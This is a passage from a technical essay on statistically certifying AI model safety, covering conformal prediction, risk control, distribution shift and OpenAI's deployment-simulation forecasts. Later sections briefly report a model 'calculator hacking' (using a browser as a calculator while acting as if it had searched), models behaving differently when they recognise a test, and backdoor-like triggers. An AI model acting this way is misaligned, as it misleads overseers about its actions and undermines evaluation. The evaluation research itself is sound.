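All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements, and Feng and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. By the same equation, if people miss 20% of failures and raise no false alarms, testing whether the labelled failure rate is below 1% only tests whether the true rate is below 1.25%. If instead they wrongly flag 1% of good answers, a perfect model passes the 299-trial rule only 5% of the time.

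A majority vote of three people reduces a 20% miss rate to about 10% if their mistakes are independent. Voting doesn't help with a harm that none of them recognizes, such as a dangerous chemical procedure that looks harmless to non-specialists. A judge that overlooks the same harm will also appear more reliable than it is, because nobody counts its mistake as a miss.

When labellers disagree, an evaluator can avoid deciding who is right by defining the loss as the share of qualified labellers who would call the answer a failure. One randomly drawn labeller per answer is enough, because the average of these pass/fail labels has the correct expected value and the exact binomial test applies. The certificate then limits how often such labellers would call an answer a failure, which is a weaker claim than a limit on how often the model does harm.

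### Choosing a judge

Developers usually try several judges or prompts before choosing one. If they pick the best using the same human labels that later estimate its error rates, those estimates will tend to be too favorable. Suppose 20 judges each catch 70% of failures and make independent mistakes, and the human-labelled sample contains ten failures. There is a 44% chance that at least one judge catches all ten and appears to have a TPR of 100%.

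Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of labels, or applying a correction such as Bonferroni if that is impossible. Bonferroni only works if the test for each judge is valid by itself, which their normal approximation does not ensure when failures are rare. PPI also requires that the judge not depend on the labels used to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to use the same labels to train a predictor and to correct it. In its simulations, this method gave narrower intervals than using half the labels for training, with coverage approximately on target. An evaluator who needs an exact cap on false certification should still use separate labels for training and correction.

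## How conformal guarantees differ from a certificate

Developers can also use labelled cases to adjust a system instead of judging it, for example to choose the cutoff of a safety filter or to decide how many possible diagnoses a medical program should list. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for making such choices. Like the tests in earlier sections, these methods work with any model and any distribution of cases, and people often describe them in similar terms, such as "valid with 90% probability". But that probability refers to a different event, so a developer who treats a conformal guarantee as a certificate can pass an unsafe model much more often than δ allows.

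### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose a model sorts messages into 20 kinds of request and gives each kind a probability. Its top choice is often wrong, so the developer wants a *prediction set* instead, a list of kinds that contains the correct one for at least 90% of messages. *Split conformal prediction*, the most widely used version, builds the list in four steps:

1. The developer fixes the model without using the calibration cases.
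2. For each of the n calibration cases, the developer computes a score that is high if the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct kind.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new message, the developer lists every kind whose score is at or below the cutoff.

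With 100 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 91st score. The correct kind for the new message has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If the 101 cases are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the overall ranking. The list misses the correct kind only if its score takes one of the last ten places, so the list contains it with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. In general,

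$$\Pr(\text{the list contains the correct answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and ties between scores can only raise this probability.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) emphasizes that the guarantee holds even if the model is extremely poor and n is small. A poor model produces longer lists. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are pure noise, each list is a random selection of answers, long enough to include the correct one as often as promised.

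The list's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the correct answer. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, coverage of 90% is a risk of 10%, so α is still the risk threshold.

### What the average hides

The 90.1% is an average over every calibration set the developer might have drawn, as well as over new messages. But a developer usually calibrates once and keeps the cutoff, so all users get the coverage of that one cutoff. If there are no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which here is Beta(91, 10). Its mean is 90.1%, but any particular cutoff can do better or worse. Coverage falls below 85% only if at most 9 of the 100 calibration cases come from the 15% of all cases with the highest scores:

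$$\Pr(\text{coverage} < 85\%) = \Pr\big(\text{Bin}(100,\,0.15)\le 9\big) = 5.5\%.$$

About one developer in 18 therefore gets lists that miss the correct kind more than 15% of the time, and 45% of developers fall short of the 90% target. With more calibration data, developers miss the target by less, but no less often. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) puts the chance of missing the 90% target at 48% with 500 cases.

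The average also hides differences between groups of cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the correct answer for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage overall. Developers can avoid this by calibrating each group separately, if they know the groups in advance and have enough cases from each.

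### Tuning a filter to an expected loss

*Conformal risk control* extends the rank argument to other kinds of loss. Suppose a safety filter has a setting λ, and higher values block more answers. Write L_i(λ) for the loss on case i at that setting, a number from 0 to 1. The method requires that a more cautious setting never raise the loss on any case, and that the most cautious setting keep it at or below α. The developer chooses the lowest λ for which

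$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The proof uses a hypothetical developer who also knows the next case's losses and chooses the lowest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the next case's expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with 1, the worst possible loss, so its setting is always at least as cautious. A more cautious setting never raises the loss, so the bound still holds.

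If no calibration case fails, the left side of the rule is 1/(n + 1), so with α = 1%, conformal risk control accepts a setting after 99 cases without a failure. A test at δ = 5% needs 299. A fixed setting that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 99 cases.

No theorem is broken here, because the guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that lead to more cautious settings. Suppose the filter has only two settings, a permissive one with failure rate R and one that blocks everything and never fails. The rule chooses the permissive one only after 99 clean cases, so the expected loss is

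$$R\,(1-R)^{99},$$

which is never more than 0.37%, whatever R is. If R is 2%, the rule chooses the permissive setting 13.5% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.27%. But nobody experiences that average. In 86.5% of calibrations, users get no answers at all, and in the rest they face a failure rate of 2%, twice the limit.

The argument fails if the developer has only one setting. A model that fails 2% of the time and has no safer setting does not meet the theorem's conditions, and its expected loss is 2% regardless of the calibration result. Requiring 99 clean cases to pass such a model is a test with an error level of 37%.

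*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) notes that the usual upper bound for a fixed predictor depends on how many errors it made on the test cases, while the corresponding bound for a conformal predictor depends on a number chosen in advance. A conformal method is suited to tuning a system because it adjusts the system to fit a set number of calibration errors. For judging a system, a test is more suitable, since it leaves the system unchanged and counts its errors.

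The table compares the two rules at α = 1%. The third column assumes pass/fail losses and a filter that the developer can adjust very finely.

| Calibration cases | Failures that conformal risk control allows | Chance that the chosen setting's true risk is above 1% | Failures that a test at δ = 5% allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | cannot certify |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 49% | 83 |

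With 10,000 cases, the two rules are fairly close. Conformal risk control still exceeds the limit about half the time, but usually by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A developer can turn an expected-loss guarantee into a high-probability one, but it takes a lot of data. By Markov's inequality, if the expected risk is at most 0.05%, the risk reaches 1% with probability at most 5%. Conformal risk control needs 1,999 clean cases to bound the expected risk at 0.05%, while the direct test needs 299 to give the same high-probability guarantee.

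### Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

Since the 1940s, statisticians have built *tolerance regions*, which contain at least a stated share of future cases with a stated probability over the data used to build them. In the example with 100 calibration cases, the developer can get one by using the 96th score as the cutoff instead of the 91st. Coverage is then at least 90% for 97.6% of calibration sets. The 95th score narrowly misses a 95% guarantee, because coverage falls below 90% for 5.8% of calibration sets. The drawback of the stricter cutoff is longer lists, because average coverage rises to 95%.

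Bates and colleagues' *risk-controlling prediction sets* extend tolerance regions to other losses. In their example, a program lists possible diagnoses for a brain scan, and the loss for leaving out a stroke is 1,000 times the loss for leaving out a normal result. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, then chooses the least cautious setting where the bound is below α both there and at every more cautious setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the chosen setting is at most α.

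The developer can search thousands of settings without a Bonferroni correction, for much the same reason as in fixed-sequence testing. The rule can choose an unsafe setting only if the upper bound is below α at the setting where the true risk is exactly α, and this happens with probability at most δ.

With pass/fail losses, α = 1% and δ = 5%, this method needs 299 cases without a failure before it can select anything but the safe fallback. If the developer can adjust the setting very finely, the selected setting's risk then averages 0.33%, a third of the limit. Conformal risk control would raise the average to 1% and block fewer harmless answers.

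The wording of these guarantees can mislead. Bates and colleagues say in their abstract that they "control the expected loss on future test points", which sounds like conformal risk control. Their formal definition gives the stronger guarantee, with α and δ as separate numbers. The "expected loss" they refer to is the risk of one particular calibrated system, not an average over calibrations.

Hultberg and colleagues strengthen the guarantee for developers who keep adding calibration cases and updating the setting, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α after every update. They prove that the usual corrections for a fixed sample size cannot achieve this, because under mild conditions the risk will exceed α infinitely often if the developer keeps updating forever. Their method adds a safety margin that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n, and they prove that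 no margin that shrinks faster can work. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, their formula keeps the system at its most cautious setting for the first 717 cases. A developer could instead run an e-process at each setting, and the 80% bet described earlier would accept a setting after 373 clean cases, but their formula is easier to apply and shows how quickly the risk approaches α.

### When more caution can raise the loss

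Some losses do not fall steadily as a system becomes more cautious. For example, a developer may want to limit the error rate among the questions a model answers. Raising the confidence required for an answer usually lowers this rate, but can increase it if most of the withheld answers were correct.

Conformal risk control can fail badly with such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyzes a known counterexample in which every setting but the safest has the same risk and fails independently of the others. Suppose five settings each fail 2% of the time and a sixth never fails. With α = 1% and 99 calibration cases, each of the five has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, so at least one shows none 52% of the time. The expected loss is then 1.03%, just over the limit. With 20 such settings instead of five, it is 1.9%.

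Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for independent cases and m settings, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), and that no analysis of this selection rule can improve on that rate in general. For 100 settings, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 cases and 0.56 with 100,000. They consider this modest, which is reasonable when α is 10% or 20%. But when α is 1%, a developer who subtracts the maximum excess from it needs about 31,700 cases to get a limit above zero.

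Learn then Test can meet the same expected-loss limit with much less data. If the developer tests each of the 100 settings against a threshold of 0.5%, with a total error level of 0.5%, the expected loss is at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%, provided that the fallback is harmless. With a Bonferroni correction, a setting passes after 1,976 cases without a failure. The exact binomial test needs less data when failures are rare, while the formula in Aldirawi and colleagues' main theorem is the same for all losses between 0 and 1. They also give a version that uses the observed variance.

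*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on *stability* instead. If removing one calibration case barely changes the chosen setting's loss, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. For a model that answers only when it is confident enough, the excess depends on how many places the cutoff moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed. If the largest such move averages one place and there are 999 cases, the error rate among answers exceeds a 1% limit by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the developer doesn't know this average, and estimating it from redrawn samples, as Angelopoulos suggests, makes the numerical guarantee approximate.

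*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts its search at the safe end and stops before the first setting that exceeds the limit. In the example with 20 bad settings, this reduces the expected loss from 1.9% to 0.27%, because a bad setting can be chosen only if the first one after the safe setting passes by chance. The general guarantee also requires stability. The paper uses the method to replace a system known to be safe with a better but untested one. The setting caps how much more likely the deployed system can be than the old one to take any action, so data from the old system can show how high the cap can safely be. The abstract describes this as "provably enforcing the user's declared risk tolerance", but the method controls expected loss, so a particular deployment may still exceed the tolerance.

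### Two guarantees in one medical summarizer

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to a language model's summaries of medical documents. One part of the system flags summary sentences that the source may not support, and the other shows the reader source sentences that seem to be important and missing from the summary.

A document counts as a failure if it contains an unsupported sentence that the system does not flag. The system flags every sentence whose support score is at or below a cutoff, so raising the cutoff can only add flags. Conformal risk control therefore applies, and it keeps the expected failure rate at or below 15%.

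For omissions, the loss is the share of missing important sentences that the system fails to show. The system shows a source sentence only if it passes two cutoffs, one for importance and one for being absent from the summary, so the pairs of cutoffs have no single order from permissive to cautious. Bedi and colleagues use Learn then Test on 441 pairs in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most text. With 95% confidence, the chosen pair has an expected loss of at most 15%. If no pair passes, the system shows the whole source document. The two cutoffs have to be tested together because calibrating the importance cutoff alone and then adding the other raised the average loss to between 19% and 50%.

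At these levels, Learn then Test needs at least 19 calibration documents, while conformal risk control can leave its most cautious setting after six documents without a failure. In 100 random splits of each of five collections, the average loss was 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. Bedi and colleagues attribute the wide margin for omissions to the high-probability guarantee. The margin leaves readers with more to read, and in the three collections with the longest documents, the system showed them 62% to 72% of the source text. These averages directly test the expected-loss guarantee, but they are less informative about the high-probability guarantee, which limits how often a single calibration ends up above 15%.

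Bedi and colleagues state both guarantees precisely, one "in expectation" and the other with confidence over the calibration data, and say that both are relative to labels from GPT-5. When they applied the cutoffs to 15 records of doctor-patient conversations, the omission loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's.

### When tuning cannot reach the target

A filter can only choose among the answers a model gives. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out what share it has to withhold. Suppose a model fails on a share μ of all questions and the filter withholds a share w of its answers. Even if every withheld answer was a failure, the remaining failures are at least μ − w of all questions. For these to be at most a share α of the answers given,

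$$\mu - w \le \alpha(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

A model that fails 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. Neither more calibration data nor a better bound can lower that minimum, and a filter that cannot identify failures perfectly has to withhold more. On one collection of factual questions, the models Kotte tested failed 80% of the time on average, so they had to withhold at least 78% of their answers to reach the same error rate.

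Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models. At strict targets, the simplest method found an acceptable cutoff in 51 of them, and a betting method did so in 80. Many of the models' failure rates were far above the targets, so most of the cases without an acceptable cutoff are unsurprising.

Kotte's simplest method is a high-probability test, although Kotte calls it "standard CRC" (conformal risk control). It computes a Hoeffding bound at each cutoff and limits the probability of choosing an unsafe cutoff to δ, which is 10% in the experiments. The rule with the added 1 does not limit this probability. A reader who combined Kotte's guarantee with the rule from elsewhere would expect at most 10% of calibrations to end above the target, but nearly half might.

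### Judging one new case

Conformal methods can also produce a p-value for a single case. If s_i are the calibration scores and s is the score of the new case, the *conformal p-value* is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n+1}.$$

The null hypothesis says that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The rank argument shows that this p-value is valid. (Split conformal prediction computes such a p-value for every possible answer and lists the answers with p above α.)

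Suppose a monitor gives suspicion scores to 999 ordinary conversations, and a new conversation scores higher than all but four of them. Its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An evaluator who investigates every conversation with a p-value of 1% or less will investigate about 1% of ordinary ones on average. The p-value does not measure how many attacks the monitor misses. A low p-value is evidence only that this conversation is unusual, not that the model is safe.

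The evaluator can reverse the null hypothesis by calibrating on 999 conversations known to be harmful and releasing a new one only if at most 1% of harmful conversations would look as harmless as it does. A type-I error is then the release of a harmful conversation. Cho and Sun's rule for releasing programs computes p-values this way, by comparing each new program with incorrect ones. The evaluator must still assume that new harmful conversations resemble the collected ones.

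### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, a guarantee that holds for each input separately is practically useless for inputs that are unlikely ever to recur exactly. A developer might want such a guarantee so that no user gets a worse one than another. But if a method promises 90% coverage for every individual input, each of the 20 kinds of request must be on the list at least 90% of the time, whether or not it is plausible, so the list has at least 18 entries on average. If the answer is a number instead, the method must give an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time.

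The calibration data contain no information about the exact input x. Another distribution could be identical except in a region around x so small that the sample almost certainly missed it, and any answer could be correct there. A method that works for both distributions therefore has to allow for every answer. Suppose a filter releases an answer only when a list with 99% coverage for every input leaves out "harmful". For the same reason, the filter can release at most 1% of answers to new inputs, even if they are all harmless.

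Conformal prediction can give guarantees for groups because the calibration data can include other cases from the same group. Vovk's *conditional* version compares a new case only with calibration cases in the same category. Each category gets its own average guarantee but needs enough calibration data to support it. Like an average guarantee over all cases, a certificate for all use does not certify the model for chemistry questions specifically, let alone for a single prompt.

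### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* guarantees, for a single input, that no small change to it will alter the answer, because the evaluator can check this claim on that input. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

The evaluator makes many copies of an image, adds random normal noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, *smoothed* classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the true share of noisy copies that get this answer. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every image within a distance of

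$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Neyman and Pearson's theory of most powerful tests identifies the worst case, in which a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the answers. The share p then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than r.

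The evaluator has to estimate p, and can do so with the same binomial arithmetic as before. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99% with 95% confidence, and r is 2.33σ. The evaluator must choose the answer beforehand, for example from a small separate sample. If the lower bound on p is one half or less, the method gives no answer.

The only randomness comes from noise that the evaluator generates, so the guarantee needs no assumption about where the image came from. It covers every attack within the distance r, including attacks not yet invented, whereas *PROSAC* covers particular attacks on a sample of images. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original, and it covers only small numerical changes to the input. A paraphrased prompt or a photograph from another angle is usually much farther than r from the original.

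An evaluator can combine smoothing with a certificate by drawing images at random and counting a failure whenever the smoothed classifier gets an image wrong or cannot guarantee its prediction within the required distance. If each smoothing guarantee has an error level of 0.1%, an evaluator who finds no failures in 332 images can certify, at δ = 5%, that attacks within that distance succeed on less than 1% of images.

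### Choosing a guarantee

| Method | Object guaranteed | What the probability ranges over | Assumptions | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | the risk of one fixed model | calibration data | independent cases from the stated distribution | yes |
| Split conformal prediction | a list for the next case | calibration data and the next case | exchangeable cases | no, but the list may contain every answer |
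| Conformal risk control | the expected loss on the next case | calibration data and the next case | exchangeable cases, a loss that falls with caution, a safe fallback | no, it uses the fallback |
| Tolerance regions and risk-controlling prediction sets | the risk of the chosen setting | calibration data | independent cases, a loss that falls with caution, a safe fallback | no, they use the fallback |
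| Conformal p-value | whether one new case fits the calibration cases | calibration data and the new case | exchangeable cases, if the null is true | yes, for that case |
| Randomized smoothing | a stable answer to one input | noise that the evaluator adds | normal noise, a limited distance | yes, for that input |

A certificate is best for deciding whether a finished model may go into use, and split conformal prediction is best for showing a person which answers are plausible. Conformal p-values help to spot unusual cases, and smoothing is used to check whether tiny changes to an input could alter the answer. The choice is harder when setting a filter, which can be set to limit either the expected loss or, with high probability, the loss itself.

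The case for limiting expected loss is strongest when the developer recalibrates often. A company that tunes a separate filter for each of 1,000 hospitals can expect an average failure rate of at most 1% across them, while using less data from each and blocking fewer answers than a certificate would. Expected loss is also the right quantity to limit if harm is proportional to the number of failures. A high-probability guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining δ of cases can be. The twenty-sided die from the first section satisfies a 5% cap even for a model that always fails, but its expected loss is then 5%, which violates a conformal guarantee at 1%. A guarantee on expected loss can also hold under dependence that would invalidate a certificate. In the earlier example of a model that fails throughout a session or not at all, the cases within a session are exchangeable but not independent,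 and conformal risk control calibrated within the session still works.

When a developer sets a filter once and millions of people then use it, the case for a high-probability guarantee is stronger than the case for one that holds on average. All of these users share the same calibration data, so an unlucky draw does not average out among them. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, such a draw can leave the filter's coverage below 90%, even if other developers get better coverage. Farzaneh and Simeone accept that high-probability methods may reject some safe settings, because in return every selected setting meets the limit with high probability. A public authority that has to answer for each approval needs this kind of guarantee.

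A developer can also tune a filter by expected loss and then certify it on fresh cases, but the target loss should be well below the certificate's threshold. If the developer uses 99 clean cases to tune a finely adjustable filter to an expected loss of 1%, the filter passes the 299-trial test only 25% of the time. Tuning it to 0.1% with 999 clean cases raises that chance to 77%.

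## When test conditions differ from use

Fresh calibration cases are useful only if they resemble the cases the model will handle later. Tests and conformal methods both assume that the two come from the same distribution. In practice, evaluators often take their cases from a benchmark or last month's traffic, while the people who rely on the result care about next month's traffic. The guarantees so far all concern Q, the distribution of test cases, and not P, the distribution of cases in use.

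### What a clean test implies about use

Kaur constructs a case in which the failure rate in testing is unrelated to the failure rate in use. Suppose a model fails on every request in one dialect and on no others, and the dialect makes up 0.01% of test prompts but 99% of real ones. The model passes the 299-trial test 97% of the time, and the certificate is correct for Q, because the failure rate there is far below 1%. In use, it fails on 99% of prompts. The dialect's share of test prompts can be arbitrarily close to zero, and its share of real prompts arbitrarily close to 100%. So unless the evaluator assumes some link between P and Q, a clean test puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

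One possible link is a limit B on how much more common any case can be in use than in testing. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on case x. Then

$$R_P=\sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x)\;\le\;\sum_x B\,Q(x)\,\ell(x)=B\,R_Q.$$

If no case is more than 10 times as common in use as in testing, a 1% bound on the failure rate in testing becomes a 10% bound in use. To support a 1% bound in use, an evaluator has to show a 0.1% bound in testing, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure instead of 299.

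Another link is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between a group's share of real cases and its share of test cases, over all possible groups. If this distance is τ, then

$$R_P\le R_Q+\tau,$$

because the cases that are over-represented in use exceed their test share by τ in total, and each can add a loss of at most 1. A distance of 5 percentage points turns a 1% bound into 6%. More test data cannot remove those 5 points, so this link never supports a threshold below 5%. It also applies to conformal prediction, where a list with 90% coverage in testing keeps at least 85% in use. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) likewise notes that conformal guarantees can tolerate bounded departures from exchangeability.

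The evaluator rarely knows B or τ. Samples can show that two distributions differ, but showing that they are close is much harder, because the group of cases that matters may be one nobody has thought to compare.

### How far safety tests are from real traffic

Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does little to cover the queries that the benchmarks miss.

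Kaur limits this finding to ordinary traffic. Real use also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark of attacks could closely resemble these, as its designers intend, even if it is far from ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Similarity scores also do not give a value for B or τ.

A different experiment does give minimum values for τ and B. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share labelled as tests therefore differs by at least 93.5 percentage points, so τ is at least 0.935. The records it did not label as tests made up at most 1.1%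 of any kind of conventional test but 94.6% of real traffic, so B is at least 86. With values this large, neither link turns a clean result on a conventional test into a useful bound.

A test whose conditions differ from use can be too harsh or too lenient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks that missed an increase in errors. Language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

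### Failures that testing almost never triggers

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how badly an evaluator can misjudge a model by looking only at its inputs and outputs. The model does worse under a certain condition, called a *trigger*, which is present in a small share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of real ones. For example, a self-driving car might be tested in very little snow and then sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region. Similarly, a language model might be tested on few toxic messages when some of its users write little else.

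Suppose that 0.01% of test trips involve snow, all real trips do, and the evaluator samples 299 test trips. Compare a car that never fails with one that fails on 10% of snowy trips:

1. The sample contains no snow 97% of the time.
2. Without snow, the two cars produce the same results, so the evaluator makes the same estimate for both.
3. Their failure rates in use are 0% and 10%, so that estimate is wrong by at least 5 percentage points on average across the two cars.
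4. Even if the evaluator is always right when the sample includes snow, the average error is at least 97% of 5 points, or about 4.9 points.

Srivastava's theorem gives the minimum error as (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where m is the number of test cases and L is the difference the trigger makes to the failure rate. Here the minimum is 2.4 points, half the direct argument's figure. Certification has the same problem, because any test based on these 299 trips that certifies the good car 95% of the time also certifies the bad one at least 92% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of including even one in snow.

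An evaluator who thinks of snow can test in snow. Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose their own cases, and scatters the triggers at random so that every choice has the same small chance of hitting one. But then the triggers are just as rare in use, on average, and the proven error is tiny. Srivastava has to assume that whoever controls the conditions of use holds a secret cryptographic key in order to make triggers that are impossible to find in practice but always present in use. That describes a planted backdoor better than an ordinary fault. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and do not imply that typical models contain such triggers. However, an evaluator could miss the fault in the snow example, even if nobody held a key, by not thinking to test in snow.

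Srivastava also shows that inspecting a model's internals can get around the limit. However, that result assumes the evaluator has samples from real use, and an evaluator who can also score the model's answers could run the ordinary test on those samples.

### Sampling from real traffic

If a model is already in use, an evaluator can draw calibration cases at random from its traffic. The new assumption is that future traffic will resemble the sample, and that the users in the sample resemble those left out. A new model has no traffic yet, so Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, borrow it from the previous one:

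1. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. A grading model counts each known kind, and its rate in the simulation becomes the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real traffic.

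They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Before seeing the outcomes, they registered three hypotheses. The first two were that simulation would forecast better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in the nine categories those prompts cover. The table shows the p-values for these two comparisons. A low value is evidence for simulation.

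| Version of the forecasts | Compared with the previous model's rates | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two input errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The results do not support the first hypothesis. Williams and colleagues also say the final result for the second hypothesis is not confirmatory, because they found and corrected the errors after seeing the outcomes. Simulation looks better in their descriptive results. Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases across three releases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

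The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in 0.003% or more of answers. This is close to a certificate in form, with the null hypothesis that such a behavior exists. In a sample of about 700,000 answers, a behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5%. If there are at most ten new kinds, a Bonferroni correction keeps the total error at 5%. The audit found none. The 5% assumes that the audit notices every kind that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for this is one fairly common behavior, *calculator hacking*, that it would have caught in an earlier release. (The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.)

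Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. If an evaluator had set a threshold of 10 per 100,000 and tested 100,000 simulated answers, allowing up to four failures, the model would have passed about 97% of the time, although its real rate was 3.5 times the threshold.

Williams and colleagues traced the error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and comparing the resulting rates with its real ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation, but they can't control what users ask.

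An evaluator could use past forecasting errors to set a safety margin. To support a limit of 10 per 100,000 when the real rate may be five times the simulated one, the evaluator needs about 150,000 clean simulated answers instead of 30,000. For a 21-fold error, the evaluator needs about 630,000. This assumes that the next forecast's error will fall within the margin, which a few past releases cannot guarantee.

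The conversations also left out business customers, API use and file attachments, so the forecasts are most reliable for the kinds of traffic that were included. The same grader scored simulated and real answers, so any harm it misses in both would not show up as a forecasting error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside evaluators have no access to private traffic, but they can use public data instead. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data.

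Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because an unreleased model could do real damage on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had the original records, a copy of the code and similar aids, a third model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This approach replaces the old premise with the assumption that simulated tools behave like real ones in the situations that lead to harm. OpenAI has since used it before a release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, but this comparison doesn't bound either model's risk.

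### Reweighting the test cases

If an evaluator knows how use differs from testing, the weights P(x)/Q(x) from importance sampling can correct for the difference. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of ordinary questions and 1.5% of coding questions. If coding makes up 10% of the test and 50% of use, weighting raises the estimated failure rate from 0.33% to 0.85%. The correction works only if the model fails equally often on coding questions in testing and in use. Statisticians call a change *covariate shift* when the mix of cases changes but the chance of failure on any given case stays the same.

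The evaluator usually does not know the weights. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a system that must answer at least a set share of questions while keeping the error rate of its answers below a limit. They prove that if the evaluator knows only a maximum for the weights, no method can certify this for every possible shift, however large the samples. For example, suppose prompts may be up to twice as common in use as in the test, and half of the test prompts lead to a failure, with no visible pattern. Real traffic could then consist entirely of these prompts or contain none of them. Unlabelled samples of traffic will not reveal which, because almost no prompt appears twice.

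The practical method assumes that cases fall into groups fixed in advance, and that only the size of each group changes. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version with exact weights issued a certificate in 583 and the practical version in 8, with no violations in either case. A simpler method without a guarantee showed statistically significant violations in 662. On real data, the practical method refused to certify when the reading questions changed from one collection to another based on news articles. Refusing so often is a drawback, but it is the right response when the link between test and use is too weak.

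### Monitoring after release

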